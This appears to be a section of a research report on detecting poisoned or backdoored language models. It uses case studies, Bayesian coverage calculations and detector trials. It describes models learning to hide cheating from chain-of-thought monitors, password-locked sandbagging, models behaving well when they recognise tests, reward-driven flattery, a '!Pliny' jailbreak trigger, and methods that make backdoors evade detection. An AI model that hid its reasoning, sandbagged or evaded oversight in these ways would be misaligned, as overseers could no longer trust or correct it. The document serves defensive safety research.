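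Two days is quick, but the change could show up in any conversation, and hundreds of millions of people were using the model. Before release, OpenAI's benchmarks looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so it had only these impressions to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

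OpenAI was less sure about the cause. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. One of these changes was the new reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI's account doesn't describe any check for hostile ratings.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accident that took much longer to explain, in which its models started putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and a safety researcher asked it to include the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in its check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the first connection to the cause only after it released GPT-5.4,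 around March 2026.

The clue was that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other answers. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage nerdiness was higher for the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

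OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate without them. This is encouraging for a defender, because a planted behaviour might also leak outside its trigger. But the leak also affected the next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, and its instruction data contained many mentions of goblins that earlier models had written.

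OpenAI had access to its own reward signals and all its training outputs, and it still needed about four months to find the cause. It was also lucky that the reward favoured the word "goblin", which people remember and a program can count. If the reward had favoured one company's database software, few users would have complained, and nobody would have had a reason to count mentions of that company.

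### Accidents that only the developer could find

Many models write out their reasoning, often called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises incriminating reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out while continuing to misbehave, and users would see no difference in the answers.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accident of this kind at Google. Google meant to apply a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's work, but mistakenly applied it to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of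 cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of cheats, every 100 cheats at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a big improvement. In a comparable run without the mistake, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably responsible. The run with the mistake was small and Google didn't use it in any product, so it can't show how soon the company would have noticed the same error in a released model.

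At Anthropic, the error did reach released models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that the reward could depend on the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same technical fault had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. Opus 4.6 also had a separate exposure in under 0.01% of its samples.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that reading 100 random samples of what the reward function received would probably have exposed the larger fault, provided the reader knew what to look for. That fault affected 8% of episodes, so 100 samples would almost certainly include an affected one. For the smaller fault, which affected 0.01%, the chance is about 1%, so it would probably have been missed. The post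 also proposes an automatic test, in which a program changes only the reasoning in a training episode and checks whether the reward changes.

OpenAI later built an automated system to scan its past training runs and found a similar fault in its own models. Automated graders had seen the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking and of a series of released models from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI tested for damage and found no clear loss in people's ability to monitor the reasoning.

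Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis, but explains why it can't rule out a small effect. The fault affected 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a dangerous aim in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked down only those episodes, that would be 15 episodes in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Over a very long training run, this might be enough to teach the model not to mention the aim, without changing its overall monitorability score. The reviewer guesses there is about a 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this sort.

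| Accident | Who noticed | How long it took | What earlier checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | Two days | Good scores, a popular trial, a few uneasy testers |
| Goblins | Users and staff | About four months from first sighting to cause | No benchmark had dropped |
| Google's misplaced penalty | Google, analysing an existing run | Never reached a product | Suspicious words had become rarer |
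| Anthropic's exposed reasoning | Anthropic | Long enough to affect three models | Two models had been released with the fault |
| OpenAI's graded reasoning | OpenAI's automated scan | Several releases | No clear loss of monitorability, even in hindsight |

### How far accidents can stand in for attacks

Nobody was trying to hide any of these mistakes. Engineers could still inspect the faulty reward, and the people who had written it could explain what they meant to do. An attacker would choose a behaviour within the model's normal range and would leave misleading evidence or none. A careful poisoning should therefore take longer to find than an accident of similar size.

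The accidents on record are the ones that somebody noticed, traced and published. An error that made a model slightly worse at advising pensioners might have gone unnoticed for years. The typical delay before known accidents were discovered is therefore probably too short an estimate even for accidents in general.

A clumsy attacker may still be caught faster than OpenAI caught its goblins. In May 2025, somebody at xAI made an unauthorised change to the instructions of Grok, its chatbot on X, which then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI announced the cause within days. However, those instructions were a short text that any engineer with access could read, whereas nobody can read a model's weights that way.

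Grok was also involved in the accident that most resembles a backdoor. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that typing "!Pliny" removed Grok 4's safety restrictions. Pliny is someone who publishes jailbreaks, and Banerjee attributes the effect to xAI having trained the model on X posts full of them. He found no evidence that anyone planned it. Jailbreakers were likely to type that word eventually, so the trigger was much easier to find by chance than an obscure one chosen by an attacker.

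### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

In 2025, people noticed a suspicious pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, but couldn't trace its cause. The security company CrowdStrike reported that November that the model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when a prompt contained no sensitive terms, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning.

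Deliberate sabotage of software for the Chinese government's opponents might produce results like these. The Washington Post, which had covered an earlier version of the research in September, listed sabotage among the possible explanations, along with the model having learned from worse code for those regions. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the cause was a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to follow them may have given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its code. CrowdStrike hadn't tested this hypothesis.

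The Tibet prompt added an industrial control system as well as a place, so the place may not explain the whole rise in flawed code from 19% to 27.2%. The Post's article put the rate for industrial control systems alone at 22.8%. If both figures count flaws in the same way, the industrial setting could account for nearly half of the rise. A fair test would compare the Tibet prompt with the same request for a neutral place. By the formula used earlier for small biases, telling 19% from 27.2% takes about 410 answers of each kind, and more if the testers tried many sensitive phrases and reported the most striking result.

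Testing more prompts could rule out some explanations. If bad training code were responsible, for instance, the quality should also drop for remote regions with no political significance. But sabotage and a side effect of political training could produce the same answers. Distinguishing them would require DeepSeek's training data, or a control model given all the same training except the political part, and outsiders have only the finished weights.

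DeepSeek released the model in January 2025. The pattern became public about eight months later, although anyone could have tested for it from the first day.

### Whether a backdoor in use gives itself away

A reasonable objection is that poisoning might be harder to hide in practice than this suggests, because a backdoor does no harm until it produces bad output, and bad output is evidence. Suppose each harmful use has a 1% chance that somebody notices and reports it. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one report is about 10% after 10 uses, 63% after 100, and nearly 100% after 1,000. A model with hundreds of millions of users could reach 1,000 harmful uses in minutes.

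Banerjee takes this argument seriously, although he worries about poisoning more than most people. He imagines Chinese agents planting a backdoor that weakens any code written for American organisations, which the developer discovers nine months after the harm begins to spread. He then doubts this scenario, because a backdoor that responds to so much ordinary code would quite plausibly be found in testing before release. One that responds only to an obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only code that contains the phrase. He also considers a broad political bias relatively easy to detect.

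Banerjee also points out that if a developer is sure nobody has altered its copy of the training data since training, it can feed all the prompts, including the trigger, back into the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. He notes that this would take a lot of computing for a whole training set, but a million alignment examples amount to only 1% of the traffic of a service that handles 100 million prompts a day. The developer would still need to recognise the misbehaviour, and the method won't reveal a trigger that never appears in the data.

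An attacker can leave little evidence by using the backdoor rarely. As Banerjee notes, agents who have already broken into a few important codebases could put the trigger phrase there themselves. Ten uses a year against carefully chosen targets might do more damage than a million random ones. The 1% chance of a report is also a large overestimate for some attacks. If the model gives the attacker forbidden help in a private conversation, no victim is present to complain. The uses also aren't always independent. If a bank doesn't review its agents' code, a hundred flaws may be no more likely to cause a report than one.

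Past sabotage is another reason not to rely on the lack of reports. Banerjee cites Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Stuxnet became public in 2010 only because it had spread to computers outside its target. He also cites Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed nuclear designs to Iran. He knows of few other cases, and suspects that the most successful sabotage stays secret, since victims don't like to admit it and attackers have no reason to.

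This survivorship argument explains why an empty record is weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that attacks have happened, since the record would be just as empty if nobody had ever poisoned a major model. The argument also applies much better to narrow attacks than to broad ones. A backdoor used ten times against one company could easily leave no public trace, but a poisoning that changed millions of ordinary conversations would probably cause complaints, as the GPT-4o update did, even if nobody traced it to an attacker.

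### What a developer would have to report

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all disclosed embarrassing training errors that outsiders could hardly have discovered. That is a good sign, though an intrusion is harder for a company to admit than a bug.

Outside attention seems to affect how much OpenAI publishes and when. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called the company's first statement on the flattering model "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller one that followed within days. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a commentator who, on 28 April 2026, was puzzling over an instruction about goblins in the system prompt. OpenAI published its explanation the next day, which may be a coincidence. When Redwood Research reviewed the draft on graded reasoning, OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important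 questions. The reviewer still wrote that the post would not convince a reader who assumed the company was selecting favourable evidence.

The law would rarely force the issue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers these events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if it results in death or injury
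- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control over a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under this definition, a developer that found a planted preference for one company's products wouldn't have to report it. Nor would a developer that found a backdoor that writes insecure code before anyone got hurt. A lawyer could argue that the first item covers poisoning, since poisoned data changes a model's weights, but only if someone died or was injured. The last item might cover a secretly loyal model that deceived its developer, if the loyalty was dangerous enough. The duty also falls only on the model's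 developer, so a data vendor that caught one of its workers planting examples wouldn't have to tell the state.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its definition of an incident closely follows California's, so it would miss most of the same cases. California also exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. Customers might therefore never hear about a poisoning, even if the developer reports it to the state on time.

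## Calculating what a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer traces its alignment data, screens the examples, tests the model, scans the weights and monitors the released product, and finds no poisoning. The developer can now be more confident that the model is clean, but how much more depends on how likely these checks were to find poisoning if there was any.

### How far a clean result lowers the probability

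Let p be the prior, the probability before anyone runs a check that an attacker has successfully poisoned the model. Let c be the coverage, the probability that the checks together would find a successful poisoning of whatever kind the attacker chose.

Take 1,000 models, with a prior of 10% and coverage of 20%. Attackers have poisoned 100 of the models, and the checks find 20 of these and miss 80. If there are no false alarms, all 900 clean models pass. So 980 models pass, and 80 of them, or 8.2%, are poisoned. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general formula for the probability of poisoning after a clean result:

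p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

If coverage is 90%, only 10 poisoned models pass along with the 900 clean ones, so a model that passes has a 1.1% chance of being poisoned. Reducing that chance from 10% to 1% takes coverage of about 91%.

| Prior | Coverage 20% | Coverage 50% | Coverage 90% | Coverage 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
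| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

A clean result never raises the probability of poisoning. In the first example, the developer has a 2% chance of finding a poisoning, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 98% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 8.2%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the original 10%. Since finding a poisoning would raise the probability, finding nothing must lower it at least slightly, unless the checks have no coverage, in which case it stays the same.

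False alarms change the formula a little. If the checks flag a share f of clean models, a clean result multiplies the odds of poisoning by (1 − c)/(1 − f) instead of 1 − c. With a prior of 10%, coverage of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the probability falls to 8.6% rather than 8.2%. A check is therefore useful only if it flags poisoned models more often than clean ones. Lamerton and Roger's Petri test of their smallest loyal model did not meet this condition. The original model looked loyal more often than the loyal one did, so an innocent conversation was twice as likely to come from the loyal model.

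The prior is a judgment, because there are no confirmed cases from which to calculate a base rate. It has to rest on things like how many people could alter the data and what an attacker would gain. One reasonable person might choose 1% and another 10%, but they can still agree on what the checks achieved, because coverage of 20% cuts anyone's odds of poisoning by a fifth. An auditor would do better to report the coverage and let readers supply their own priors. A statement that a model is "99% likely to be clean" may mean very little, since someone with a prior of 1% could say it without running any checks.

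### Building coverage from its parts

The checks catch some kinds of attack much more often than others, so a single figure for coverage has to be an average. To calculate it, the developer lists the plausible kinds of attack, estimates what share of attacks each accounts for, multiplies each share by the checks' detection rate for that kind, and adds the results.

Suppose 30% of plausible attacks use a fixed trigger phrase, and the checks find these 88% of the time, which is about what Microsoft's scanner achieved on its main test. Suppose they find all other attacks 5% of the time. Then

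c = 0.30 × 0.88 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.299

or about 30%. From a prior of 10%, a clean result leaves 7.2%.

A perfect scanner for fixed triggers would raise coverage only to 33.5%, while raising the detection rate for all other attacks from 5% to 50% would bring coverage to 61%. After a clean result, attacks without a fixed trigger account for about 95% of the remaining probability of poisoning, so a second scanner for fixed triggers would have very little left to find.

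The shares are judgments too, and attackers can change them. If attackers read about the scanner and only 10% still use fixed triggers, coverage falls to about 13%. Against an attacker who knows every check and can carry out any attack equally well, coverage is the lowest detection rate on the list, 5%. Most attackers are probably not that capable. A contractor who can only submit examples may not know which checks the developer runs. This gives developers a reason to keep the details of their checks private, though secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge those checks.

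An estimated detection rate can also be too high because a model behaves differently during tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that capable models can recognise attempts to provoke misbehaviour and behave well in response, so a lack of observed failures is no longer strong evidence of robustness. If a set of tests would catch half of all planted behaviours of some kind, but the model recognises the tests 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the real detection rate is 5%. The paper suggests that auditors train simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to predict whether it is in a test or in real use. If the predictions stay better than chance, the model has information it could use to behave differently. This doesn't show that it uses the information, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the behavioural tests.

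### Checks that share a blind spot

If two checks each miss half of all poisonings, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that together they miss only a quarter. This is correct only if their misses are independent. If both checks miss the same half, the second adds nothing. In general, when two checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of all poisonings, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

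where r is the correlation between their misses. With two checks that each miss half and a correlation of 0.8, both miss 45%, so the pair finds 55% of poisonings rather than 75%.

The error grows with the number of checks. Suppose a developer runs three scanners, each of which finds 88% of fixed triggers and 5% of everything else, so each has coverage of about 30%. Multiplying their miss rates gives a combined coverage of 66%, which is too high because all three are weak against the same attacks. If their misses are independent within each kind of attack, they find nearly all the fixed triggers but only 14% of the rest, for a combined coverage of 40%. If they also miss the same models within each kind, coverage stays at 30%.

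The best public data on how detectors overlap come from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that in nine rounds of tests on image and text models, the average correlation between detectors' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. Some of that correlation is to be expected, because any two good detectors will agree on most models simply by being right. If half the models are poisoned and two detectors are each right 90% of the time, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.64 even when their errors are independent. Many of the TrojAI detectors were also versions of one team's program. The figures therefore suggest that detectors share some errors, but fewer than the high correlations imply.

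Reese and colleagues also tried combining the detectors' scores. They measured success with a loss that is highest for confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. On the main test models, a combination had the best score in all nine rounds. On a further set of withheld models, the best single detector beat both combinations in four rounds, and in the question-answering round one combination scored 0.70, slightly worse than always outputting 50%. Combinations of detectors from different teams did better than those from a single team, as one would expect if detectors built in different ways share fewer blind spots.

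A developer can reduce the overlap by choosing checks that rely on different evidence. A record of who wrote an example doesn't depend on what the example says, and a weight scanner doesn't depend on which prompts a tester thinks of. Even then, if the same AI model screens the data, judges the test answers and reads the logs, an attack that fools it could get past all three checks.

### Planting known poisons

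The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant poisons and see how many a separate team finds. The team should have the same tools, time and budget as it would for a real release, and shouldn't know which models are poisoned or how many.

TrojAI did this on a large scale. The US standards institute NIST and its partners built clean and poisoned models, and research teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages. NIST ran the detectors offline on models the teams had never seen, so the teams could not examine the models by hand or tune a detector to the answers.

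A detector's results depend heavily on which poisoned models it is tested on. In a round with language models, the best detectors from four teams separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. But NIST had included only poisoned models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, one did roughly no better than random guessing. A less reliable trigger might still suit an attacker, for instance one who can use it many times. Weaker backdoors aren't always harder to detect, though. In an earlier question-answering round, detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones.

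BAIT, one of the detectors with a perfect score, did much worse on the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned. NIST warns that its leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset used and don't indicate a detector's general quality. The limits are even greater for alignment data. Reese and colleagues say they had little opportunity to study poisoning during instruction tuning or training on human preferences, and searching datasets for poison was mostly outside the programme's scope.

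A trial also needs clean models, because a team that flags every model will catch every poisoned one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately made difficult. One team trained five models. Two were trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which makes them similar to backdoored models. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours looking for the two underperformers. It flagged all three honest models and one underperformer, and cleared the other underperformer, so it classified only one of the five models correctly.

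With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two out of five right. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models (including five from a practice round) and one team of searchers are too few to estimate a detection rate. But the result shows that a team can search hard with good tools and still do worse than guessing.

Accidental quirks can cause false alarms even if nobody plants distractions. Reese and colleagues found that clean models sometimes learn shortcuts that resemble planted triggers, such as associating cows with grass. A trial that includes only a few clean models may miss these false alarms. Microsoft's scanner raised none on its 13 clean models, which is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as about 21%.

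These trials all come from governments and research groups. No leading developer has published a trial in which it planted poison in its own alignment data and had a separate team run its normal checks. A developer could run such a trial safely by poisoning copies of the data and training models it never releases. It would also have to confirm that each planted poison survives later training stages, since coverage concerns only successful poisonings.

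Some of the planters should try to evade the checks, as a real attacker might. Hughes and colleagues tried this by training models to closely match an unpoisoned original whenever the trigger was absent, leaving fewer side effects to detect. The method worked reasonably well for a negative tone, with an average attack success rate of about 68%, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that it wrecked. For harmful requests, the success rate was only about 9%, compared with 39% for ordinary poisoning. Hiding a backdoor can therefore weaken it or break the model. The method also requires control of the training process, so a trial meant to represent a dishonest contractor shouldn't include it.

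### How many plants a trial needs

If the true detection rate is d, the chance of finding all n independent plants is dⁿ. At a detection rate of 90%, a team would find all 29 plants only 4.7% of the time. Finding all 29 therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

| Detection rate to establish with 95% confidence | Plants needed if the team finds them all |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
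| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

If the team misses one plant, it needs 46 plants to support a rate of 90%, and if it misses two, it needs 61. These figures apply only to plants of the kind in the trial. Finding 29 rare trigger phrases is no evidence that the team would find a slight bias towards one company. Establishing 90% for each of ten kinds of attack would take at least 290 plants. This is expensive but not unreasonable, since Hughes and colleagues trained about 800 poisoned models for their benchmark.

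The developer could instead plant one example each of 29 very different attacks. Finding them all would support a detection rate of 90% across the range of attacks they came from, provided the 29 were a random sample of that range. But nobody has a list of all possible attacks to sample from, and people planting attacks tend to choose ones they already know how to build.

Published detection rates also need confidence intervals. For one of the two planted behaviours, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models, or 88%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 95%. That interval assumes the 41 models are independent samples of the backdoors the scanner might meet, but they all had the same trigger and planted output. Two were downloads, and the other 39 came from 13 combinations of base model and training method, each run three times with different random seeds.

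The repeated runs gave different results in five combinations, where the scanner missed one model and found the other two. The trial therefore provides some information about how the scanner's success varies between models, but none about how it varies between triggers, because the trigger never changed.

A rough correction for this uses the correlation r between the results for two models that share a trigger. The 41 models are then worth about

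41 / (1 + 40r)

independent trials. If r is 0.3, they are worth about three, and the interval widens to roughly 35% to 99%. Adding more models with the same trigger would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 in this case. One trigger isn't enough to estimate r, so nobody knows the right interval. For the same number of training runs, 41 models with 41 different triggers would have been much more informative about the scanner's chances against an unfamiliar backdoor.

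The same problem affects audits. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their AI investigator 896 times with each set of tools, but on only 14 different planted behaviours. The investigator's success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, more than twice the rate on the hardest. The researchers warn that a benchmark built around a single training method could create false confidence, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which method best represents future models.

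### Estimating how much a search has missed

Software engineers have planted errors in programs since at least the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills at IBM proposed adding known faults before testing. Suppose testers find 60 of 100 planted faults and 3 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found about 60% of the real faults, so the program probably has about 5 and they have missed 2. The usual objection is that planted faults tend to be easier to find than real ones, in which case the estimate is too low.

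A developer could do the same with a dataset by adding known poisoned examples and counting how many the reviewers catch. But the examples in a real attack resemble one another, whereas faults in a program usually don't. If a reviewer had an independent 60% chance of catching each of 100 real poisoned examples, missing them all would be practically impossible. But because the examples are similar, the reviewer may recognise nearly all of them or none, just as the filters caught older attacks but missed Phantom Transfer. A thousand planted examples of one attack therefore count as little more than a single trial, so the developer needs to measure how many different attacks the reviewers catch.

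Capture-recapture can estimate how many poisoned examples reviewers missed without anyone planting examples first. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch more and see how many have marks. Software inspectors have adapted the method by having two people search separately. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 poisoned examples, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's examples, so the second reviewer's 15 are presumably half of the total, which would be 30. Together they have found 25, so about 5 remain.

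This calculation assumes that the two reviewers search independently. If both look mainly for rare words, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimated number of remaining poisoned examples will be close to zero, however many plain-looking ones both have missed. The method also can't produce an estimate when neither reviewer finds anything, which is the case a developer with a clean result needs to understand. It is more useful after a first discovery, for judging how much of the same poison is still in the data.

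### What the lack of public cases shows

The same reasoning applies to the public record. If each of the four steps from odd behaviour to a published finding has a 47% chance, a poisoning has about a 5% chance of being publicly disclosed. The chance that the public hears about none of N poisonings is then 0.95ᴺ, which is 51% for 13 poisonings. There would have to be 59 for a 95% chance of hearing about at least one.

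| Chance that each poisoning becomes public | Most that could happen with an even chance of no reports | Number needed for a 95% chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 | 299 |
| 5% | 13 | 59 |
| 20% | 3 | 14 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |

The lack of reports is still evidence that there have been few poisonings or none. If nobody had ever poisoned a major model, there would certainly be no confirmed cases, but with 13 poisonings there would still be no confirmed cases about half the time. The lack of confirmed cases therefore favours zero poisonings over 13 by about two to one, and zero over 59 by about 20 to one.

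The absence of public cases is weak evidence about whether the prior for a single model should be 1% or 10%. Suppose there have been 100 major releases. If each had a 10% chance of poisoning, and each poisoning had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be no public cases 61% of the time. If each release had a 1% chance of poisoning, there would be none 95% of the time. The absence of cases is therefore only 1.6 times as likely under the lower prior.

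The record is even weaker evidence than this, for two reasons. Recent poisonings have had less time to become public, so each has less than a 5% chance of being known by now. Disclosures also aren't independent, because they depend on company policy. Suppose that one company in ten would disclose half of the poisonings it suffered and the others would disclose none. The average chance of disclosure would still be 5%, but if all 59 poisonings hit the same company, chosen at random, there would be a 90% chance that none would be disclosed.

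### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Whenever finding something would make a hypothesis more likely, failing to find it makes the hypothesis less likely. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, often associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, is therefore wrong if taken literally, but it is a useful warning that the effect can be tiny. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland used it in this sense in 1995, as the title of a note about clinical trials that people cite as proof of no difference when the trials were too small to detect one.

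In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elliott Sober applied the probabilistic version to fossils. If two species had a common ancestor, there were once intermediate forms, and a fossil of one would be evidence for the common ancestor. Failing to find such a fossil is evidence against a common ancestor, but very weak evidence. Very few organisms leave fossils that anyone finds, so the search would be nearly as likely to fail if the ancestor had existed as if it hadn't. The same reasoning applies to a clean scan, where coverage takes the place of the chance of finding a fossil.

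Sober also discussed an older example from the physicist Arthur Eddington, in which someone fishes with a coarse net and concludes that the sea contains no small fish. Casting the net more often doesn't help, because small fish would escape every time. Similarly, testing a model on a larger number of ordinary prompts doesn't help if none of them contains the trigger.

### Threats that no check could find

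A sceptic may object that a threat every check would miss is not worth discussing. If no result could count against the claim that a model is poisoned, it looks like the claim that there is an invisible dragon in Sagan's *The Demon-Haunted World*. The dragon's owner explains away every test by adding that the dragon floats, gives off no heat and has no body.

The objection is right that no check can lower the probability of a poisoning it could never find. When coverage is zero, the probability after the checks equals the prior. But a poisoning that all current checks miss could still be discovered in other ways. The planted behaviour produces output when the attacker uses it, the attacker may confess, and someone may develop a better method later. An undetected poisoning is also more plausible than an invisible dragon, because people have built poisoned models in laboratories and some attackers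 would have a motive to do the same to a real product.

Researchers can test whether the checks would miss a certain kind of attack, even if they can't tell whether a particular model contains one. They plant the attack and run the checks, as Draganov and colleagues did when they built Phantom Transfer and tried to filter it out. If the checks find the planted attacks, the sceptic has good reason to worry less. If they don't, the developer knows that a clean result is no evidence that a model is free of that kind of attack.

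It then has to lower the prior instead, for example by letting fewer people alter the data or requiring a second person to approve each change. Cutting the prior from 10% to 5% reduces the risk as much as adding checks with 53% coverage. The size of this cut is also a judgment, but the cut doesn't depend on recognising the poison.

The sceptic's objection also applies to the bad habit, among people who worry about poisoning, of responding to every clean result by imagining a subtler attacker. Suppose the prior probability of poisoning is 10%, made up of 3% for attacks with fixed triggers and 7% for attacks that the checks can never find. After a clean scan that would have caught 88% of the fixed triggers, the total falls to 7.6%. The probability of an undetectable attack rises slightly, from 7.0% to 7.2%, because the scan has ruled out some of the alternatives. It stays at about 7.2% however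 many more scans for fixed triggers come back clean. Someone who ends up at 20% must have learned something else or changed the prior. Writing down the list of attacks, their shares and the prior before running any checks makes such a change easy to spot. It also prevents a developer from dropping an attack from the list after finding that its checks can't detect it.
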